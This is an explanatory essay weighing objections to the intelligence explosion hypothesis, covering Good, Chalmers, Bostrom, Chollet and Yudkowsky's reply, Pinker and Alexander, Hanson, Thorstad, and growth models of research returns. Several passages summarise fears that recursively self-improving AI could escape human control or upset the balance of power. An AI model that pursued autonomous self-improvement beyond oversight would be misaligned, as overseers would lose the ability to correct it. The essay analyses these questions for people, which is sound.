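# Objections to the intelligence explosion hypothesis and how well they hold up

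## What the intelligence explosion hypothesis claims

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the prediction that once artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good at building AI, its capabilities will rise at an accelerating rate and soon far exceed human intelligence. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build a better one still.

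For decades, people discussed the hypothesis mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities, as the philosopher David Chalmers complained in *The Singularity* (2010). More recently, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

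### Good's argument and its successors

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In a widely quoted 1965 statement, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence ...", and people would never need to invent anything again. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the twentieth century ended.

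Most of this is close to true by definition, because a machine that beats everyone at everything will also beat everyone at designing machines. But the premises don't justify the word "unquestionably", since they don't establish how much better the next machine would be, or whether the one after that would be any easier to design.

Chalmers made the argument more precise by dividing it into stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, a much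 slower timeline than the one people now argue about.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) emphasizes how fast AI could go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. It distinguishes slow transitions, which take decades or centuries, from moderate ones that take months or years and fast ones that take minutes to days. The online guide *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At first people supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, and the rate of improvement then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

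### Five claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately, and most objections reach only one or two of them.

1. AI can do AI research. Systems can take over the work of the engineers and scientists who now build them, including the choice of what to work on. Tests of AI agents on research tasks bear on this claim most directly.
2. The loop sustains itself. Each gain in capability speeds research up by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Economists who think ideas are getting harder to find doubt this, and they argue through growth models and estimates of the returns to research.
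3. The loop runs fast. Critics who point to shortages of data, money or compute (the processing power for training AI systems, running them and testing research ideas) are mostly disputing the speed, though a bad enough shortage would stop the loop altogether.
4. The rise goes far past human level. Here philosophers have done much of the objecting, starting with whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep going up.
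5. The result is dangerous. Chan and colleagues fear that AI would outpace society's ability to adapt, that people would lose control of it, and that whoever held it could escape every check on their power. A critic can grant everything else on this list and still think the danger overstated.

Data from inside AI companies are relevant to all of the first three claims. The record of past forecasts and the dispute over forecasters' credentials affect how much to trust anyone's confidence, for or against the hypothesis, rather than challenging any particular claim.

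Writers differ on what "far past human level" means. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) meant systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, meant general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level, which would let machines make discoveries at 100 to 1,000 times the human rate. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, takes it to mean machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators. An objection that refutes the most extreme of these versions may not refute the others.

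The speed of self-improvement doesn't determine how far it goes, since a fast loop could run out of improvements early and a slow one could continue for a century. The claim that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous has a separate history, which is obscured because most people who repeat Good's line about the last invention leave out its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) kept that condition. Yet Good opened his article by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early.

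### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they define the term differently. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed nearly thirty publications that define it or a related term, and found that most of the terms never caught on. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report three main usages. Some people mean any feedback from AI into AI development, others require enough feedback to make growth faster than exponential, and a third group requires the AI to work fully autonomously. The company Anthropic uses the term in the third sense. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and adds, "We are not there yet."

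In the broad sense, the process is plainly under way, and it is not unusual. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, points out in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and that railroads carried the materials for new railroads. Ball calls this weak recursion. Strong recursion would mean that a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, and as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

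In a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist Ramez Naam offers a finer scale with five types. In Type 1, AI tools make human researchers and engineers faster. In Types 2 to 4, the AI works with increasing autonomy, but diminishing returns still hold, so each round of improvement takes more effort than the last. Type 5 is the runaway loop to superintelligence, which needs accelerating returns. Naam sees real progress on Types 1 and 2, no clear evidence yet for Type 3 and none for Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

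*Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a case from the lower part of the scale that fits Naam's Type 2, in which powerful models train and improve smaller ones. The researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours, then handed the job to an AI agent. A week later, the agent had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes by finding better starting values and similar adjustments that Karpathy had missed, none of them very novel. The resulting chatbot was about as capable as a model from 2019 and could not have taken over the agent's job, so the improvement was not recursive.

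Naam's scale conflates how much people still do with how strong the feedback is. Feedback can fizzle out with no people in the loop, and could in principle run away with people still in it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two using a "reproduction number", a concept borrowed from epidemiology. This number compares the extra research productivity that an improvement brings with the extra difficulty of making further progress. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the total gain levels off at twice the first improvement. If each leads to another 1.2 times its size, the gains grow for as long as that ratio holds. On this account, the tipping point depends on the ratio, not on a particular level of intelligence.

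### Three loops, three explosions

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, doing the research that firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC do now. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, as well as the factories and mines needed to produce them. The software loop has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

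The loops could produce three kinds of explosion, depending on how many are running. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms and training methods alone, with a fixed stock of chips. An AI-technology explosion would also need better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion would need all three loops. Forethought put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for software, 75% for AI technology and 90% for the full stack, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict. It estimated the room for growth before physical limits at about 12 factors of ten for software, 18 for AI technology and 23 or more for the full stack. These factors measure effective compute, which is processing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they are best read as informed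 guesses.

The ordering is still informative, even if the numbers are not. The explosion that could happen most suddenly is the least likely to keep accelerating, while the one most likely to keep accelerating can't happen until factories are built. If a critic shows that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion, that rules out the sudden version but not the slower ones. The current dispute is still mostly about software because, as Chan and colleagues explain, companies can use an improved system for further research almost immediately.

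### Three patterns of growth

A common way to model the loop uses a single equation, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out. Let A be the capability of AI, t time, and k a constant. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side of the equation is the speed of improvement, and the exponent p sets how strongly present capability feeds into that speed. If p = 0, there is no feedback, and A grows by the same amount every year (linear growth). If p = 1, the speed is proportional to A, so A grows by the same percentage every year (exponential growth). If p is above 1, the percentage itself rises as A rises, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a finite date (hyperbolic growth).

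If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, Bostrom's formula gives linear growth when recalcitrance rises at the same pace, exponential growth when recalcitrance is constant, and hyperbolic growth when recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.

The table compares three curves that start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5. The hyperbolic one has p = 2.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
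|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The exponential curve doubles every five years. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so it doubles infinitely many times within ten years. Yet at year 2.5 it is the lowest of the three curves, at 1.33, compared with 1.41 for the exponential and 1.5 for the third. This is one reason a short run of data does little to show which curve growth is following.

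Hyperbolic growth is the mathematical form of an old argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling, the next takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. Nobody seems to expect this to happen literally. The 2026 Forethought paper treats the infinite point as a sign that the model must fail somewhere before it, and gives a further reason to doubt that the point could be reached. AI improves in rounds, and unless the time per round shrinks toward zero, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the gain in each round. Capability could still outgrow every exponential, so proving that the infinite point is impossible would do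 little to weaken the hypothesis.

### Fast progress without an explosion

People often mistake fast exponential growth for an explosion. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need, has lately doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth per year. If the doubling time stayed at four months indefinitely, the gains would be enormous, but the growth would still be steady and exponential.

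A doubling time that keeps shrinking because AI is doing the research would point toward an explosion. Anthropic says the doubling time did shrink, from an earlier seven months, but one change could be a one-time speedup. The three models Anthropic gives as examples do not show even that. They managed tasks of four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that, so task length grew by a factor of about 22 in the first year and 8 in the second. However, three models from one company are far too few to fit a trend to.

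Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of advances into months or less, which they call a qualitative shift from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. Loosemore would count even a century-long climb to 1,000 times the human level as an explosion of sorts. The stricter definition is better, because under the looser one almost any continued progress would confirm the hypothesis. But the stricter definition has an odd consequence, as Noah Smith points out in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Nobody counts AI's recent progress as an intelligence explosion, even though in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve.

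By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but they still need people to choose directions and rescue work that goes wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the feedback from AI systems into AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. Because this feedback loop is already partly running, the argument is now partly about how strong it is and how quickly it is changing. Much of the data that could answer those questions is held inside the companies.

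## Philosophical objections to the hypothesis

One of the main objections is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so there is nothing for an explosion to increase. Another is that anyone who predicts an explosion needs very strong evidence, which nobody has produced. Neither objection depends on company data or on any measurement of AI research.

### Chollet's case for impossibility

"The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras, argues that improving a brain alone cannot raise intelligence indefinitely, because intelligence also depends on a creature's body, surroundings, upbringing and culture. Chollet wrote that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He added that a gifted person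 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, had few chances to use that gift. He compared tuning only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

Chollet then applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve its great problems. Civilization solves those problems, using billions of brains over thousands of years and storing the results in books and computers. Since no single person could build a superhuman AI, he concluded that no single AI will build one greater than itself. He expected AI to contribute to civilization, which would keep improving AI at a roughly linear pace, as it already does.

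Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered François Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's one formal argument used the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, to conclude that general intelligence doesn't exist. But "all possible problems" includes problems in worlds without any pattern, where, unlike in our world, the past is no guide to the future.

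Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 5/6. A fixed rule that always answers 0.73 does better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred tosses. Laplace's rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the fixed rule does very badly. A person is more general still, because a person can notice that a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, and Laplace's rule cannot. None of these methods is best in every world, but they can still be ranked clearly from narrow to general, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that humans are at the top of that ranking.

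On culture, Yudkowsky's main example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Human players learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger opponents, and nobody could work the game out alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and far surpassed the human masters in three days. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why reasoning in general, or scientific investigation, should be different. At least one strong reason is that a Go program finds out immediately, and without error, who won, while a scientist may wait years to learn whether an idea was right. Self-play suits tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly and reliably, and much scientific work can't be checked that way.

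Training language models on a great deal of human culture as text has since provided another way around the problem. This partly supports Chollet, since the culture turned out to be indispensable. But needing it does little to slow growth if a machine can absorb it within months and every copy of the machine starts out with all of it. Another part of Chollet's evidence is out of date. In 2017 Chollet could point out that every AI system was extremely specialized, good at playing Go or labeling photographs and nothing else. A single model now writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts.

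The argument from human geniuses is weaker. Human brains differ little from one another in size, speed or design, so we can learn little from the achievements of the cleverest people about a machine that differs from them in all three. Yudkowsky asks why any argument like this doesn't also rule out humans. The same reasoning, applied to the smartest chimpanzees, who never built a rocket, would imply that humans couldn't have reached the Moon.

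As for the power of civilizations, thousands of brains linked by slow human speech clearly don't add up to one brain thousands of times better. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Chollet had also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which Yudkowsky found startling. Yudkowsky guesses that AI progress might go 50 times faster if researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had no better computers. He thinks it would probably go at most 5 times faster if computers were 1,000 times faster but the researchers were ordinary. Much of today's dispute over computing power is about whether a figure like 50 is realistic.

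Chollet's last argument was that self-improving systems are everywhere and none of them explodes. Robots help make better robots, and empires use their armies to win the resources for larger armies, until bottlenecks and opposition slow them down. Chollet also claimed that such systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, which the growth of the world economy refutes. But exponential growth isn't an explosion, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. Yudkowsky attributes this to human bureaucracies but doesn't argue for that explanation. If the cause is instead that good ideas are running out, machines will face the same problem.

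Chollet's claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible therefore fails, but Yudkowsky doesn't argue that this makes one likely. Most of his reply shows that Chollet's conclusions don't follow from his premises. Both agree that a mind needs some experience of the world to become good at anything, and the remaining question is how much. Chollet assumed it needs a lot, while Yudkowsky thought three days' worth might be enough, and in 2017 neither had a way to find out.

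### Pinker, Alexander and the general factor

The objection came back in 2026 in a less absolute form. In September the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime skeptic about AI doomsday scenarios, to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and set out the skeptical case there. He argues in part that the scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, extrapolated from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. Pinker regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that can know only as much about the world as observation and experiment allow.

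In November, Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Hollis Robbins scored the exchange in the novelist's voice and summarized the objection as "Smarter at what?"

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay in Notes from the Circus, the writer Mike Brock objects to treating intelligence as a measurable quantity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner ranked models by school grade, from a preschooler (GPT-2) to a smart high schooler (GPT-4), and extrapolated the trend. Both assume a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence, and Brock says nobody has justified that assumption. His *The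 Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, also in Notes from the Circus, contrasts two definitions of intelligence. Chollet defines it as efficiency at acquiring new skills, while Bostrom means roughly the ability to find means to an end. A model could improve a lot by one definition and hardly at all by the other.

Alexander replied to Pinker's September letter with an open letter. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He expects the rise to level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He adds that Pinker has repeatedly doubted further progress since GPT-2. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker has conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

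Alexander also has evidence that different abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call g and that Pinker has defended in print. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

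These correlations are weaker evidence than Alexander takes them to be. A bigger model has usually been trained on more data of every kind, so it would improve at everything at once even if no skill helped any other. Similarly, rich countries have better roads and better orchestras than poor ones, but building roads doesn't improve orchestras. To support the hypothesis, Alexander needs evidence that training aimed at one skill improves the others. Alexander does say that other skills have often improved without specific attempts to train them, which is the right kind of evidence, but it comes mostly from a period when companies got their gains by making models larger in general.

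The letter also revives a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not one thing. A snake, for example, is long but thin, and a bubble has a large surface but almost nothing inside. The joke works because a machine such as a cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, so nobody has to decide which dimension matters most. Today's AI models, by contrast, are far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. Alexander accepts this and expects the models to pass the human level in their weak areas too if improvement continues, but whether it will continue in those areas is part of the dispute.

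A general factor also only ranks systems by intelligence and doesn't measure how many times more intelligent one is than another. The writer Richard Hanania recounts suggesting to Pinker by email that years of debate over g have primed people to imagine a single line on which every animal and machine has a place. If there is no such line with proper units, Loosemore's machine with 1,000 times human intelligence is not a well-defined prediction, but a machine that does every kind of research better than any human is still a well-defined prediction and an alarming one.

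Pinker's other point, that knowledge requires observation, is true of any mind, but how much this slows a machine down depends on the field. Reasoning alone cannot establish how a new drug behaves in the liver. In AI research, the experiments are themselves computations, so the delays come from obtaining chips and completing training runs rather than from patient trials or growing seasons.

### Whether skill at mathematics and coding spreads

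The economist Robin Hanson considered a more practical version of the question in a post on Overcoming Bias, written after METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Hanson imagines a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and sells mathematical consulting to the world. This might work as a way to pick talent, since people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. But it would fail as a plan for getting rich, because the world buys little mathematical consulting and the training wouldn't make people much better at other jobs. AI companies may be in a similar position, since their models have improved fastest at mathematics and coding, plausibly because results there are easy to verify.

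Hanson recalls the underlying question from 1984, which is whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning anything or a big library of particular skills. In the first case, an AI that became superb in a few key areas could quickly pick up the rest, whereas in the second, developers would have to work hard on one field after another. Hanson leans toward the second view and thinks clever people mostly have better hardware for running the same inherited collection of skills. Even if AI improved itself explosively at mathematics and coding, Hanson expects it would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

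Some of Hanson's evidence is thin. If AI made programmers much more productive, economists would expect programmers' total pay to rise, and Hanson says it hasn't noticeably risen. But a reader objected under the post that the benefits of AI agents became obvious to many software engineers only about a year ago, and that companies haven't yet done a round of annual reviews and hiring plans with that knowledge.

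Hanson's argument leaves much of the hypothesis intact. Better algorithms and training methods come largely from mathematics and coding, so an AI that rapidly improved itself at those two would be most of the way to a software intelligence explosion. A proponent can answer "Smarter at what?" with "at AI research", the only ability the feedback loop requires. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the argument for an intelligence explosion works just as well with some other capacity in place of intelligence.

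The objection that intelligence consists of many different abilities can still apply within AI research, which involves more than mathematics and coding. Researchers also have to choose which problems are worth months of computing time and notice when a promising result is an accident. These judgments are hard to verify, and AI systems still rely on people to make them. If AI improved only at verifiable tasks, the work left to people would come to limit the speed of research.

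The view matters more for what happens after the loop has run. A superb AI researcher could train systems for medicine, diplomacy or war, but the feedback for that training would come from clinics, negotiations and battlefields, only as fast as events there unfold. Hanson makes an exception for a single AI that gets far ahead in the military and security side of coding. It could upset the balance of power without being good at much else, although the risk would be smaller if many companies offered similar abilities.

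### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes the growth in intelligence that the hypothesis assumes. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

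Growth can accelerate for a while and then slow. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations instead projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Proponents of the intelligence explosion therefore have to argue that growth will keep accelerating over many factors of ten, and Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt this.

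**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean implausible before anyone looks at the evidence. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, makes the same demand of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The principle is sound, but it is of little use without a starting probability, and Thorstad doesn't give one. Evidence that is 50 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 5%, and one of 1 in 100 to about 34%. Most growth processes slow down, which is a reason to start with a low probability. But none of them had machines doing the research, so it's debatable how good a guide they are.

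**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and each catch takes longer than the last. A billion dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers wouldn't help much, because the remaining ideas would still be hard to find. He grants only that machines would be better at mastering a large stock of existing knowledge.

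Problems do get harder, but progress doesn't have to slow down as a result. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but also doubles the speed of the work. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, so growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling instead took three times as much work, it would take one and a half times as long, and growth would slow down. Whether growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on how large the diminishing returns are, which philosophical argument can't establish.

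**Bottlenecks.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad therefore thinks that one step that is hard to speed up, such as building factories or generating power, could hold up everything else. This supports the claim that a single bottleneck slows growth, but Thorstad's summary makes the much stronger claim that one bottleneck is enough to "halt" an explosion. Even a tenfold speedup in AI research would fit a decade of progress into a year. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet also applies here. He argues that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat.

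**Physical limits.** The best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, they overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts count against endless growth in hardware, but much less against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses a fixed stock of chips. Software must have a limit too, but the strength of the objection depends on how far away that limit is. A limit of 1,000 times present efficiency would still allow most of what people fear.

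**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad's most interesting reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, and found that performance in each had grown only linearly while the computing power applied had grown exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would claim.

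Whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A program that gains 400 points every few years can correctly be described as improving linearly in Elo or exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. To say that intelligence itself grows slowly, Thorstad needs a scale with meaningful units. Chollet, Pinker and Brock all deny that there is one, so a skeptic can't comfortably combine their objection with Thorstad's.

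Thorstad also asked proponents for a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had produced one. Anthropic and others have since reported that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months. This offers an answer to his challenge, though task length may not measure intelligence either, and steady doubling isn't acceleration.

### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

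The second half of Thorstad's case is that the leading philosophical defenses of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer should be able to design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers supports this by observing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

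Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with the average person is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the same ratio between gains in ability and gains in the resulting designs will hold after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also treats intelligence and design ability as interchangeable, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. If the argument is only about design ability, it fails for two reasons: Turing's machines couldn't design anything, and Turing's success suggests that the gap between Turing and the average person was large.

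These criticisms seem decisive against the Turing example. Even if the thesis were true, a thousandfold increase at 10% per generation would take 73 generations. That would be 18 years if each generation took three months, about as long as it now takes to train a leading model. To get an explosion, Chalmers needs the gains to grow or the generations to shorten, and the thesis guarantees neither.

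Bostrom's more detailed argument uses a formula that divides optimization power (the effort put into improving a system) by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement), so an explosion needs a lot of effort and little resistance for a sustained period. Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe ordinary progress: engineers might streamline the first computer emulation of a brain, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. Bostrom's example of more reading is the Library of Congress, which Thorstad remarks humanity already has, with limited benefit. (Language models have by now read an enormous amount and improved greatly, but they have not become superintelligent overnight.) Two further reasons, a single brilliant software insight and a shift toward general reasoning, are possible, but Thorstad finds no evidence for them in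 Bostrom's book.

What remains is an appeal to history, and it takes a little algebra. Let I be the capacity of a system.

1. Bostrom supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months or so, which makes its rate of increase proportional to I.
2. Bostrom also supposes that the human effort behind this was roughly constant. By the formula, recalcitrance must then have fallen as 1/I.
3. Once the system itself supplies the effort, effort is proportional to I as well. The rate of increase is then I divided by 1/I, or I², which is hyperbolic growth.

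Thorstad rejects both suppositions. Hardware capacity has doubled on roughly this schedule, but intelligence hasn't. Research effort wasn't constant either, because by 2014 doubling hardware capacity took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that, with these corrections, Bostrom's model wouldn't even produce exponential growth.

The correction about effort weakens the argument less than it appears to. The effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, but doubling every two years over that period multiplies capacity by about three million. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity, and that fell more than 150,000-fold. If effort then grew in proportion to capacity, the exponent in step 3 would be about 1.8 instead of 2, and any exponent above 1 gives hyperbolic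 growth. Thorstad's rebuttal therefore depends almost entirely on the other correction, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and assessing that claim requires the missing scale for intelligence.

### How much Thorstad's case rules out

One complaint about Thorstad's paper is that it fails to distinguish a very fast explosion from a slower kind of hyperbolic growth. Some standard economic models predict accelerating growth once AI can replace most human labor and the economy can keep producing more AI, even with strong diminishing returns. Arguments against superintelligence emerging within days don't apply to that prediction.

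In a footnote, Thorstad separates the hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which "merit serious consideration", but the paper is inconsistent about which version of the hypothesis it attacks. Sometimes it is Bostrom's, with a transition lasting from minutes to a few years, and sometimes it is any prolonged exponential or hyperbolic rise that leaves humans far behind. Bottlenecks and the slowness of building factories are good reasons to doubt the first version, but much weaker reasons to doubt a rise that takes fifteen or twenty years. Even a rise that slow would still concern people who worry about losing control of AI.

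Thorstad's stated conclusion is modest. The five reasons don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, but they put a burden of proof on its advocates, and substantial confidence is unwarranted because Chalmers and Bostrom haven't met it. That conclusion was fair in 2024 and may still be. Earlier in the paper, though, Thorstad writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and nothing in the argument supports that. Showing that two arguments for the hypothesis are bad doesn't show that it is false. Defenders now rest more of their case on estimates of the returns to software research, which may or may not meet the burden.

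Thorstad sets out three consequences that doubt about an intelligence explosion has for the fear of catastrophe. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it's harder to see how one system would dominate the world. If AI ends up less powerful, those who fear catastrophe have to explain how it could destroy humanity with ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. And if the danger is far off, today's safety research may concern machines that nobody will be using by then. The third point has lost much of its force since 2024, because the systems that worry people now are successors to ones that already do part of the research.

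## Growth models and diminishing returns to research

Economists have tried to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find by tracking research productivity, which is the growth that research produces, for example in crop yields or output per person, divided by the amount of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found it falling sharply in every case they examined. They report that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. Samuel Hammond quotes this passage in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Thorstad's figure for computer chips, that doubling capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, also comes from Bloom and his colleagues'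 work.

Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of capacity. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that a doubling of effort brings only about a third of a doubling (0.32) in productivity. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of effort brought about sixteen times as many doublings for chips as for the economy. Whether AI research could set off an intelligence explosion depends on how many doublings of AI capability each doubling of research effort brings.

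### The condition for acceleration

Most recent models of self-improvement adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let E be research effort. Leaving out constants,

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, constant research effort improves software by the same percentage every year, and if β is higher, that percentage falls as the software improves.

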